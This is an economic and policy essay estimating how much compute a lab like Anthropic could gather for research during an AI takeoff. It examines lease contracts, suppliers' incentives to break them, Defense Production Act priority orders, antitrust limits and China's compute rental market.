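Suppose a takeoff starts on January 1, 2027, and a lab in Anthropic's position wants as much research compute as possible. It has 3.5 gigawatts, of which research uses 66%, or 2.3 gigawatts. The table shows estimates of how many gigawatts each channel could add to research by three later dates, if the lab also stopped serving paying customers.

| Channel | After 3 months | After 12 months | After 36 months |
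|---|---|---|---|
| Chips moved from paying customers | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Running machines rented | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Chips taken over from another tenant | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Tranches signed before the takeoff | 0.7 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| Contracts signed after it began, including new sites | 0 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| **Total added to research** | **2.0** | **5.3** | **14.2** |
| Research compute compared with the start | 1.9 times | 3.3 times | 7.1 times |

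The figure for running machines is generous because it assumes that a second owner will offer as much capacity as Anthropic got from SpaceX in 2026, about 0.4 gigawatts in two months and 1.1 by December. The takeover row counts only Google's 110,000 chips at SpaceX, at about 2 kilowatts each.

The estimate for signed tranches starts from payments. Anthropic's long-term compute cost about $4.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Cape Fear Advisors put its longer-term committed payments at about $45.8 billion for the year to September 2027. If the quarterly bill rises by the same amount each time, the increase has to be about $2.6 billion:

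(4 × $4.9 billion) + (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) × $2.6 billion ≈ $45.6 billion

An extra $2.6 billion a quarter rents about 650 megawatts at $16 million per megawatt-year. The table assumes that this pace continues through 2027.

The 36-month figure is based on Anthropic's spending commitments, $447.5 billion of which the company expects to come due before December 2030, The Tribune reported. Subtracting the $69.8 billion due in the first year leaves about $119 billion a year, enough to rent an average of 7.5 gigawatts. Anthropic would start 2027 with about 2.4 gigawatts on long contracts, so the increase is around 5 gigawatts. The true figure could be much higher, since Anthropic has reportedly signed for 14.8 gigawatts, and its minimum payments to Amazon cover only a fraction of the capacity the two companies announced. In a takeoff, the lab would presumably use every option it has for more capacity.

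The row for new contracts is the least certain. It assumes that the lab signs for another 14.8 gigawatts in the first year, the amount Anthropic signed for in eleven months of 2025 and 2026, and that about half of it is running by the end of the third year. The 0.5 gigawatts after 12 months is a guess based on early deliveries like TensorWave's.

In the first three months, the lab would nearly double its research compute, and almost half of the gain would come from turning away customers. Its total compute, which counts toward its pooled share, would grow by only 1.1 gigawatts, or about 30%. The American stock would grow by 27% in the same three months if it kept growing 2.6-fold a year, so the lab's share of the country's compute would hardly change.

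After a year, the lab would have 7.9 gigawatts, 2.3 times its starting capacity. Newer chips do more computing per megawatt, so its computing capacity might be 2.6 times as large, again about the same growth as the country's. Contracts would let the lab keep pace with the national build-out during the first year, but it would have needed to sign larger contracts than its rivals in 2025 and 2026 to direct a much larger share of that build-out.

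The 36-month column depends mostly on what the lab does after the takeoff begins. If the American stock grew 2.6-fold a year for three years, it would end up almost 18 times larger, and a lab with 4.8 times its original power would fall far behind, even with better chips. Growth that fast may not last, since the industry would have to find the money and electricity for it. If it did last, the lab would have to sign contracts for several times more capacity in the first year than Anthropic did in 2026 to keep up, while the supply of chips, generators and powered buildings was still catching up with demand.

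All these figures assume that the lab keeps the capacity it already rents. If SpaceX gave Anthropic notice as early as its contracts allow, it could take back all of the roughly 1.1 gigawatts Anthropic rents from it as soon as the end of May 2027. That is as much as the table's contracts add in the first three months.

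## Whether owners would keep renting as AI progress speeds up

SpaceX would take its chips back from Anthropic only if it had a better use for them, and much faster AI progress could give it one. Musk has promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp" if compute gets so tight that SpaceX needs the machines back, according to CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also build models, so they too would have to choose between renting out their chips and using them. Their firm contracts make it more expensive to stop renting to a competitor, but they could still do it.

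### Rent or use

An owner does best by renting out a chip for as long as the rent exceeds what the chip would earn in its best other use, such as the owner's own AI project. Once the owner has signed a firm contract, it also has to count the damages it would owe for breaking it:

Break the contract if: value in best other use − rent > damages

Suppose Cloudco, which also trains a frontier model, and Chipco, a neocloud that doesn't, each rent 100,000 chips to Lab A at $5 per chip-hour. The numbers are invented, though $5 is close to what Anthropic seemed to pay SpaceX in June. Before AI progress speeds up, Cloudco would earn $4 per chip-hour by using its chips for its own project, and Chipco could get $4.50 from other customers, so both prefer to rent to Lab A.

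Then AI progress speeds up. A chip-hour becomes worth $25 to Lab A, whose AI systems now do much of its research, and $20 to Cloudco, whose own project is slightly weaker. Other customers pay $12, but few chips are available at that price. Before damages, Cloudco would gain $15 per chip-hour by taking its chips back, and Chipco would gain $7 by renting to someone else. Each would profit only if its gain exceeded the damages it owed.

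| Measure of damages | Damages per chip-hour | Cloudco's result from breaking | Chipco's result from breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price minus rent | $7 | Gains $8 | Breaks even |
| Lab A's whole loss | $20 | Loses $5 | Loses $13 |
| A cap in the contract | $3 | Gains $12 | Gains $4 |

If the court bases damages on the market price, Chipco has no reason to break its contract, but Cloudco gains about $7 billion a year on its 100,000 chips. A low cap on damages would tempt even the neocloud to break its contract. Standard cloud terms usually limit the supplier's liability, often to about a year of fees, but public accounts of Anthropic's much larger contracts don't mention whether they include such a limit.

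Legal scholars call a breach efficient if the chips end up with whoever values them most and nobody is worse off. *Liquidated Damages, Penalties and the Just Compensation Principle* (Goetz and Scott, 1977) introduced the term. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes had argued in *The Path of the Law* (1897) that a contract obliges people only to perform or pay damages. If the owner has to pay the tenant's whole loss, as in the second row, it breaks the contract only when the chips are worth more elsewhere than to the tenant.

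In a takeoff, a court would struggle to measure a renter's loss from a broken contract. American courts generally require lost profits to be proven with reasonable certainty, and nobody could prove what an extra month of automated research would have earned. Awards would probably be closer to the market price of the compute, so owners with their own models would break contracts too often.

Cloudco might still leave the chips with Lab A, which values them more. If Cloudco broke the lease and paid $7, it would end up with $13 an hour and Lab A with $7. Any new rent between $13 and $18 would leave both companies better off. The most likely outcome is therefore that Lab A keeps the chips but pays a much higher rent.

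Cloudco has a reason to stop renting to Lab A if it worries about making a competitor stronger. Suppose every chip-hour Lab A uses costs Cloudco $8 in future profits from its own AI business. Taking the chip back is then worth $28 to Cloudco, which is more than Lab A can pay.

An owner with a stake in its tenant has more reason to keep renting. Fortune (2026) reported that Google holds about 14% of Anthropic. If Cloudco held the same stake in Lab A, it would own 14% of the $20 an hour that Lab A gains from the chip after paying rent. That is $2.80 an hour, which offsets about a third of the $8.

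### Hold-up

The rent increase in this example is a case of hold-up, in which one company demands better terms because the other can no longer easily leave. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) analyses hold-up using the example of a publisher that rents a printing press for $5,500 a day when the next-best customer would pay only $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can cut its offer by nearly $2,000 a day and the owner will still accept. A company can extract more when its partner's next-best deal is much worse than the current one.

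When AI progress is steady, compute suppliers are more vulnerable than labs to hold-up, in which one side exploits the other's dependence to demand better terms. A data center full of TPUs has few possible tenants, which is one reason suppliers insist on take-or-pay contracts. In a takeoff, the labs would be more vulnerable, because a lab could replace 100,000 rented chips within a year or two but not within a month.

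Klein, Crawford and Alchian expected companies to respond to a large gap by owning the asset themselves, because long contracts leave too many loopholes. In their best-known case, General Motors signed a ten-year contract with Fisher Body in 1919 for closed car bodies, and demand for closed cars then rose sharply. By their account, Fisher used the contract's pricing formula to hold up GM, and GM bought the rest of the company in 1926. Ronald Coase went back to the records in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (2000) and concluded that no hold-up had taken place. The logic of hold-up would still be sound if he is right about this case.

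Anthropic Direct partly fits the prediction. Forlini reported that Anthropic expects it to become "a growing share" of its compute investments. Leasing these chips instead of buying them avoids the conflict as long as the owner, like Chipco, has no model of its own.

Owners also have a reputation to protect. Klein, Crawford and Alchian pointed out that a company that takes advantage of one customer can lose future business from others. Many cloud customers would notice if Google, Amazon or Microsoft cut off Anthropic. This risk restrains an owner much less if it thinks winning the AI race is worth more than its future cloud business.

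### What contracts leave open

Grossman and Hart, in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), start from the fact that no contract can cover every situation. The owner of the asset decides whatever an incomplete contract leaves open. Hart and Moore, in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), define ownership as the right to keep others from using the asset.

Their theory suggests that an owner could favor its own lab without breaking any contract. It could refuse to sell capacity above the agreed minimum, or give its newest chips to its own researchers first. Anthropic's guaranteed spending with Amazon seems to pay for only about a sixth of the capacity the two companies announced. Unless the contract reserves the rest, Amazon could keep it for itself during an AI takeoff without owing Anthropic anything.

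Anthropic's own warnings are mostly about suppliers acting in their own interests. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) quotes a draft in which Anthropic wrote that reliance on a few suppliers "creates complex dynamics that could give rise to conflicts of interest". The cloud companies also see Anthropic's prices and terms, which could influence how much compute they give it. dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026), citing reports on a leaked filing, linked Anthropic's trouble in securing capacity to the cloud companies' growing view of it as a competitor. The cloud companies may just be short of chips, but that shortage would get worse in a takeoff.

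Grossman, Hart and Moore also predict that an asset should belong to the company whose own efforts add the most to its value, counting only efforts that a contract can't specify. In a takeoff, this would probably be the lab with the best AI researchers, human or artificial. Labs would then want to own more of the chips they use, and those that could raise the money might buy them.

### Why pooling might grow

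A lab whose AI systems do good research can turn a chip-hour into more progress than a lab with weaker systems, so it can afford to pay more for it. Anthropic aims to become such a lab by having AI improve AI, and according to thezvi, it claims in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if this plan fails. If the plan worked, most owners would earn more by renting their chips to Anthropic than from their own projects.

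Many owners, such as neoclouds, former cryptocurrency miners and leasing companies, have no such project and would take the best offer from a tenant who could pay. A company with a struggling project might also prefer the rent. IBTimes UK reported that Nicolas Owens, an analyst at Morningstar, said SpaceX earns far more from renting out compute than from Grok. Musk has reportedly asked SpaceX's engineers to justify the compute they use, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat*.

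The value of an owner's AI project depends as much on its researchers as on its chips. More than 50 researchers and engineers left xAI in the months after SpaceX absorbed it, according to The Standard's *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told shareholders in May that Meta, too, could sell cloud computing if it ended up with more data centers than it needed.

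The best reply is that a lab has to pay rent in cash now, while its research brings in money later. At $25 an hour each, a million chips would cost $219 billion a year. A million of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips would draw about 3.1 gigawatts, a little less than the capacity Anthropic expected to have in 2026. Anthropic's $147 billion in cash, investments and credit at the end of September, plus the $81 billion from its share sale, would cover that rent for about a year. After that, it would need investors confident enough in its lead to lend it more, or suppliers willing to accept shares as payment.

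Lab A also can't fully rely on neoclouds to keep renting to it. Chipco, a neocloud, has no project of its own, but Cloudco does, and could offer up to $20 an hour for the chips Chipco rents to Lab A. At $20, Chipco would gain $8 an hour by breaking its lease and paying market-price damages. Lab A could sue Cloudco for encouraging the breach, or offer Chipco enough rent to keep the chips. Either way, Lab A would end up paying rents closer to what its strongest competitor would offer, even to owners that don't compete with it.

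Labs could still pool a lot of compute on these terms, because the lab that gains the most from the chips would pay the extra cost. This would be much harder if two labs were nearly level, because both would value the chips about equally and small differences in cash or credit would decide who got them.

### Why pooling might reverse

Anthropic's named contracts, excluding the later TPU capacity, are worth up to about $664 billion. Up to $397 billion of that, or 60%, would go to its competitors Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX. OpenAI also rents a lot from Microsoft and Amazon, but its largest supplier, Oracle, has no frontier model.

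SpaceX can take back its chips fastest, because it can end its leases without paying damages once their initial periods are over. It would then only have to compare the rent with the value of using the chips for Grok.

If an owner broke a firm contract during a six-month takeoff, it would probably not have to pay damages until the takeoff had ended, because a large commercial lawsuit often takes more than a year to reach trial. The lab renting the compute could ask for an emergency order forcing the owner to keep providing it. Judges grant these orders when money would not make up for the harm, and losing compute during a takeoff might qualify. But judges are reluctant to supervise a complicated service for months, and the owner could argue that its own project was just as urgent.

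The most convincing reason to expect cloud companies to keep renting is financial. Sales through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. The cloud companies keep a fee on those sales. If they took away Anthropic's compute, they would have less of Claude to sell, and their customers might follow Claude to another cloud.

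Google and Amazon would also damage their own investments in Anthropic if they stopped renting chips to it. Google's stake was worth roughly $135 billion at the valuation Fortune used in June. If losing Google's chips halved Anthropic's value, Google would lose about $68 billion, more than half of what Anthropic has promised to pay it for compute by 2033. Amazon holds about 9% of Anthropic. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is larger than either.

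Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that its ties to the cloud companies have already attracted antitrust scrutiny. If a company cut off a competitor's rented compute during an AI race, regulators would have an easy first case.

These reasons should be enough to keep suppliers renting if AI progress speeds up gradually and the supplier's own lab is behind. They are much weaker for a supplier whose lab is almost level with its tenant and that believes whoever gets ahead will stay ahead. Google is the hardest to predict because it has one of the largest stakes in Anthropic and also the strongest lab among Anthropic's suppliers. It could honor the leases it has signed but keep all the chips it builds afterwards for itself.

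### OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI has already stopped supplying a customer because a competitor bought that customer, although it was supplying models, not compute. The customer, Anysphere, makes Cursor, a coding tool that lets developers choose among several companies' AI models. SpaceX agreed to buy Anysphere for $60 billion in shares in June 2026 and completed the purchase in August, according to Shah and Kalia of Reuters. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX wanted a coding agent that could compete with products like OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

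On August 28, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would end Cursor's access to its models and proposed November 12 as the last day. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of control. OpenAI gave the maximum notice the contract allowed, 76 days, but immediately refused to provide future models such as Astra.

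OpenAI's stated reason was that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Musk's companies had violated contracts before. It said Musk had admitted under oath that xAI broke OpenAI's terms. This may well have been a real concern, but the decision also weakened a rival to Codex. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) concluded that access to models had become "a competitive instrument".

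OpenAI behaved much as the theory of incomplete contracts would predict. It honored the terms it had agreed to and used the discretion they left it. It also had an exit clause, so it never had to weigh damages. A change of control at one of Anthropic's neoclouds could matter a lot, though the published summaries of Anthropic's contracts don't mention one. A competitor that bought the neocloud would have to honor the lease, but it would also control the next building, the renewal and the order in which customers got new chips.

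The comparison with compute has limits. Cursor could still offer other companies' models, and its developers could keep using OpenAI's through their own accounts, so OpenAI kept some of the revenue. A cloud company that dropped Anthropic would lose far more, since the minimum Anthropic must pay Google alone averages about $17 billion a year. Anthropic would also have a much harder time replacing the chips than Cursor would replacing a model.

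### If the leader owns its chips

The leader in a takeoff might also be a company that owns the compute it uses, most likely Google. In the example, Cloudco's project would then be worth $25 per chip-hour and Lab A's $20. Cloudco would want its chips back, and Lab A could not afford enough rent to keep them.

Cloudco might be able to get the chips back by paying Lab A to end the lease. Lab A gains $15 per chip per hour from its $5 lease, and Cloudco would gain $20 by ending it, so a payment of, say, $17 would leave both better off. On 100,000 chips, that would be about $15 billion a year. Cloudco might hesitate, because Lab A could spend the money on chips from someone else. Cloudco could instead save $10 per chip per hour by breaking the lease and paying damages at the market price.

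Google could have raised DeepMind's share of American compute to about a quarter at the end of 2025 by giving it all of Google's chips, without having to negotiate with anyone. Google's managers could order much of that shift within days, and they wouldn't have to convince lenders that DeepMind could pay. DeepMind could also hold back a model it thought was unsafe to release and still have the money for its chips. But Google would give up a lot of revenue, so its management would have to be very confident in DeepMind's lead.

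To get far beyond a quarter of the country's compute, Google would have to rent from other owners, as it already does from SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft would have the same reasons to hesitate about renting to Google as Google has about renting to Anthropic, but they would have no stake in Google to make them more willing. Many of the other large clusters would still be under long contracts to OpenAI and Anthropic. Those contracts helped the two independent labs gather chips from many owners, but they would stop Google from doing the same if it took the lead.

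## What governments steer and what they leave to the market

The contracts that might keep Google from gathering chips during an AI takeoff bind only the companies that signed them. A US president could override many of them under the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, but no publicly known federal order had done so by early December 2026. Most federal action on compute affected how much companies could build and left them to decide who would use it.

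### Federal and state actions on supply

| Action | Effect on compute | Who it singles out |
|---|---|---|
| Permit order, July 2025 | Speeds up large data centers | Builders above a size threshold |
| Chip export controls | Keep more chips in the US and allied countries | Countries |
| Grid connection rules, June and October 2026 | Change how large users join the grid | Large electricity users |
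| Texas pause on data-center approvals, 2026 | Delays new sites | Builders in one state |
| Grid equipment order, August 2026 | Can block some foreign-made equipment | Suppliers with certain foreign ties |
| Emergency power order, October 2026 | Can switch data centers to backup power | Large users in 13 states and Washington, D.C. |
| Supply-chain designation, early 2026 | Told military contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic | One lab |

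The White House order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) favors data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of load and cost at least $500 million. It also lets cabinet secretaries add projects of their choice, so officials could use it to help a particular builder.

Governments use export controls to decide which countries get chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department created a way to sell Nvidia's H200 to China, provided that the sales didn't leave American customers short. That put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones but didn't rank American buyers against each other.

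Electricity rules could come closer to choosing between labs, because a data center without power is useless to its tenant. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) told six regional grid operators to justify or reform their connection rules for large users, IBTimes UK reported. In October it let PJM, the largest US grid operator, set up a register of users that need 50 megawatts or more. FERC rejected PJM's plan to connect large users without matching new supply if they agreed to reduce their use before emergencies, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*. One reason was that the plan appeared to discriminate against large users.

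Days later the Energy Department let PJM order data centers to run on their backup generators from October 13 to 16, as a last resort before blackouts. The order exempted the backup generators of critical facilities such as hospitals and national defense sites, according to Infobae's *EEUU declaró la emergencia eléctrica en 13 estados y Washington D.C* (2026). In a longer emergency, a similar order might give an advantage to a lab whose data center counted as a defense site.

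Courts may limit such orders. The department issued 61 emergency power orders in two years, compared with 21 between 1977 and 2024, according to National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*. A federal appeals court recently rejected the department's broad reading of "emergency" and so struck down an order that kept a Michigan coal plant open. Rationing power among data centers for years would probably face the same objection.

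### Who paid for Stargate

President Trump announced Stargate at the White House on January 21, 2025, alongside the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The first investors named in the companies' announcement were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, not the US government. SoftBank took charge of the financing and OpenAI of operations. Trump offered to use emergency powers to help the project get electricity.

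The government also declined to take on the lenders' risk. In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested that a federal guarantee could make it cheaper to borrow for chips. She soon withdrew the remark, and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI. A guarantee for one lab's suppliers would have given the government strong influence over who gets chips, since OpenAI needs Oracle's credit in large part because lenders have doubts about OpenAI.

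### How a priority order works

The DPA gives the president two main powers over private companies' output (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*). One lets the president put national-defense orders ahead of a company's other orders, and the government uses it regularly. The other lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities directly or force a company to accept a contract. The government used the allocation power to ration metals during the Korean War but has barely used it since.

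A priority order is called a rated order. *11.603 Procedures*, part of the federal procurement rules, describes two levels: DO orders go ahead of ordinary ones, and DX orders go ahead of both. The process has four steps:

1. The supplier receives the order and has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order, or 10 for a DX order. In an emergency, the deadline can be as short as six hours (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020).
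2. Unless an exception applies, the supplier has to accept, whatever it has already promised to others. It can't charge more than for a comparable ordinary order, according to FEMA's *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders*.
3. If the supplier can't otherwise deliver on time, it has to delay its ordinary customers, even if their goods are ready to ship.
4. The supplier places rated orders with its own suppliers for whatever it needs, so the priority passes down the supply chain.

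Suppose a cloud company expects 100,000 new chips on June 1 and has promised 60,000 to Lab A and 40,000 to Lab B. The Pentagon then hires Lab B for a defense project that needs 70,000 chips on that date and authorizes Lab B to use the Pentagon's rating to get them. The cloud company has to give Lab B 70,000 chips, which leaves 30,000 for Lab A.

Lab A probably couldn't recover damages from the cloud company, because section 707 of the Defense Production Act protects companies from liability for obeying an order under the Act. In a takeoff, this protection would remove the main cost of breaking a compute contract. Lab B would still have to pay about what other customers pay, so a priority rating wouldn't help a lab that had run out of money.

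The rules also let a customer turn an existing order into a rated one, which takes priority from the day the supplier receives the change. The government could therefore favor a lab by adding a rating to compute contracts the lab had already signed, as long as the compute served a defense program.

One exception would affect rented compute differently from captive compute, which a company keeps for its own models. A company can refuse a rated order for something it provides only for its own use if it has filled no outside orders in the past two years. If it has sold some, it has to accept orders up to the quantity or share of output that it sold. SpaceX could probably have refused an order for its compute at the start of 2026, but since then it has rented more than a third of its capacity to Anthropic. Google could likewise refuse orders for the chips DeepMind uses more easily than orders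 for those it rents to customers. The rental market may therefore make it easier for a government to redirect its country's compute.

Another exception lets a supplier refuse a private customer that sells the same service, which would stop a hyperscaler from using a defense contract to take a neocloud's chips. A lab that only rents compute wouldn't face that obstacle.

### What limits the power

The Defense Production Act (DPA) defines national defense broadly, including energy production, homeland security and space, according to the Mercatus Center. But the government can no longer use the Act to seize property or control prices, as *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* notes, so a chip owner would keep its chips and its rental income.

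Allocating compute across the whole market would be harder to defend in court than giving priority to a few orders. The president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption. Rozenshtein adds that courts are skeptical when an agency claims vast powers under an ambiguous law. A lab that lost its chips would have good grounds to sue, but in a short takeoff the ruling would matter only if it came within days.

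Congress had extended the Defense Production Act through September 2026, but the administration was still using it in October to spend $150 million on gasoline and diesel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. This suggests that Congress extended it again, at least in part.

Officials may get what they want by threatening to use the DPA. In November the Washington Post reported that Pentagon leaders had considered using it to pressure Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang as chief executive. *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia* (Cook, 2026) reports that an unnamed official told the Post the government could use the law to move more of Nvidia's output into military work. The Pentagon said the discussions "never happened". If the Post was right, officials saw control over chip production as leverage over a company's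 management, not as a way to pool compute.

### The designation that could have cost Anthropic its chips

The government's dispute with Anthropic was the closest it came to deciding who gets compute. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA to obtain Claude without Anthropic's bans on its use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Lawfare reported that by the end of that week the administration had apparently dropped the idea and had moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead.

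The label required military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic. Amazon and Google, Anthropic's main compute suppliers, are military contractors. Rozenshtein told Lawfare that the label, read as broadly as possible, was "effectively a death sentence" because Anthropic would lose its compute.

That didn't happen. Anthropic signed its largest contracts with Google and Amazon in March and April, around the time a court suspended the designation on March 26. On August 27 the judge ruled that the designation was "illegal and baseless" retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. The suppliers evidently expected that the order would be read narrowly or that Anthropic would win in court.

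Anthropic lost its challenge to a second designation, under a different law, by two votes to one in September. It has contested that ruling too, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The designation restricts the use of Anthropic's products in certain government contracts, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Renting chips to Anthropic doesn't involve using Claude, so the direct effect on its compute is probably small, but Anthropic could lose sales that help pay for the chips it rents.

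Even at its broadest, the designation would have taken compute away from one lab without assigning it to another. The chips would presumably have gone to whoever paid most. Trump's new task force on AI doesn't seem to have a role in allocating compute either. Its duties are to study risks, consider rules for reporting security incidents and advise the president within 120 days, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

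### What competition law allows

American competition law treats a lab that rents chips from many owners much more leniently than labs that combine their chips. An ordinary lease is a deal between a buyer and a seller, but labs that agree to share compute are competitors, and the Sherman Act bans their agreement if it unreasonably restrains trade.

A joint research project could still be legal. Courts weigh its benefits against the harm to competition, and if the partners notify the government in time, anyone who sues them and wins can usually recover only actual losses instead of three times as much. The labs would have trouble arguing that the project needed to cover everything they do. A full merger of the leading labs would probably violate the Clayton Act, which bans acquisitions that may substantially reduce competition.

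Long leases can also raise competition concerns. Federal Trade Commission staff warned in a January 2025 report that partnerships between cloud companies and AI labs could affect other developers' access to compute. Regulators would have a stronger case against a lab that rented half the country's chips, especially if its contracts stopped the chips' owners from serving competitors.

The DPA offers a way around these limits by letting the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors. Companies that follow such an agreement have a defense against antitrust claims. FEMA, the federal emergency agency, set one up for medical supplies in 2020. With the government's approval, labs could therefore pool their own chips at much less antitrust risk, even if they paid for everything themselves.

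### China's rental market

Chinese labs without their own clouds also rent compute, but most of the large suppliers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Huawei, develop AI models themselves. Alibaba invested heavily in Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, and reportedly provided much of the money as cloud credits. Amazon similarly funds Anthropic and supplies it with compute. Another Chinese lab, Zhipu, spent most of its research budget on compute services, according to the prospectus for its share sale. DeepSeek is an exception because the hedge fund behind it bought its own cluster.

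Chinese companies also rent capacity abroad. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centers to get access to Nvidia chips. US export rules restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies but generally didn't stop them from using chips remotely in another country. A Chinese lab can therefore rent chips abroad that it couldn't legally import, though the US could restrict that too.

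The Chinese state intervenes more directly than Washington in who can buy which chips. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Beijing had approved imports of Nvidia's H200 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. It had earlier reported that Beijing told state-funded data centers to use Chinese chips. The approvals favored three large companies but didn't combine their compute, and they don't show how many chips arrived.

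State programs mostly spread compute across regions and users. China's "East Data, West Computing" project, launched in 2022, steers data centers toward eight regional hubs, many of them inland, where power is cheaper. Local governments built too many sites, and Reuters reported in July 2025 that many data centers ran at only 20% to 30% of capacity and that officials planned a national network to sell the surplus. Such a network could help a lab find spare chips for smaller jobs, but it couldn't help the lab find one cluster big enough for a large training run.

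Cities also give smaller companies vouchers to help pay for compute. The Financial Times put their typical value at $140,000 to $280,000. At a rent of $2.74 an hour, the larger amount would pay for about a dozen H100s for a year:

$280,000 ÷ ($2.74 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 12 chips

In 2025 Shanghai offered 600 million yuan (about $84 million) of vouchers. That would rent roughly five megawatts for a year at the price Anthropic pays Nscale. Vouchers help many small companies experiment, so they spread compute out instead of pooling it.

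Leases probably pool a smaller share of compute in China than in the United States. The largest Chinese owners of compute also run leading labs, and no independent lab is known to rent from several of them on the scale of OpenAI or Anthropic. ByteDance may still direct a large share of the country's compute, because it buys more chips than most of its rivals and rents additional chips abroad.

There is no reliable figure for how much of any Chinese lab's compute is pooled. China's industry ministry reported 788 exaflops of AI computing capacity in mid-2025, equivalent to about 800,000 H100s. Epoch estimates that Chinese customers owned just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of that year, equivalent to about a million H100s. The two totals roughly agree, but neither shows which labs use the chips. Epoch's figure also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent from foreign owners,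 and smuggled chips are hard to count.

### Whether a state should merge its projects

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a state-led AGI project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, in which the leading labs would "voluntarily" merge and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. He thought the largest training cluster might cost more than $1 trillion and need about 100 gigawatts by 2030.

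Companies have so far found money on that scale without Congress. Anthropic and OpenAI have together committed more than $1.6 trillion. But they plan to spread the money over many sites, and Anthropic's conditions and OpenAI's weak sales make some of the spending doubtful. If investors lost confidence, Aschenbrenner's case for public money would look stronger.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought doubted that merging rival labs into a single project would clearly speed up progress. They acknowledged that it could combine the labs' compute, but expected less competition and more bureaucracy, either of which could slow progress. The value of merging thus depends on how much of the labs' research is duplicated and how well one organization would use the combined chips.

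Epoch AI's *How Big Could an "AI Manhattan Project" Get?* (2025) concluded that a national project in the United States could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, roughly two years ahead of the existing trend. The scenario assumes that spending matches the Apollo program's peak share of the economy, 0.8% of GDP or about $240 billion a year, and that the government directs enough electricity to the project.

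OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute commitments for the next few years together average about $310 billion a year, more than Epoch's scenario assumes. The comparison is loose, since the labs are renting compute and Epoch's national project would buy it. Still, a project of the size Epoch describes would add less today than it would have in 2024, and much of its advantage would have to come from putting the compute under one management.

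*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warns that rivals would notice a giant state project and might sabotage its data centers. A lab that leased from many owners would be harder to cripple, because its chips would be spread across dozens of sites. But it would be exposed to weak security at any of them, and a country that saw the lab as a threat might attack it anyway.

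The government could use the DPA to give one lab priority for new chips, which would be less drastic than a merger. That lab's share would grow month by month as suppliers delivered. Officials would have to choose the lab early, because priority would work best on chips that suppliers hadn't yet delivered to someone else. They might also choose badly, and competitors that lost chips would have less chance to show that the choice was wrong.
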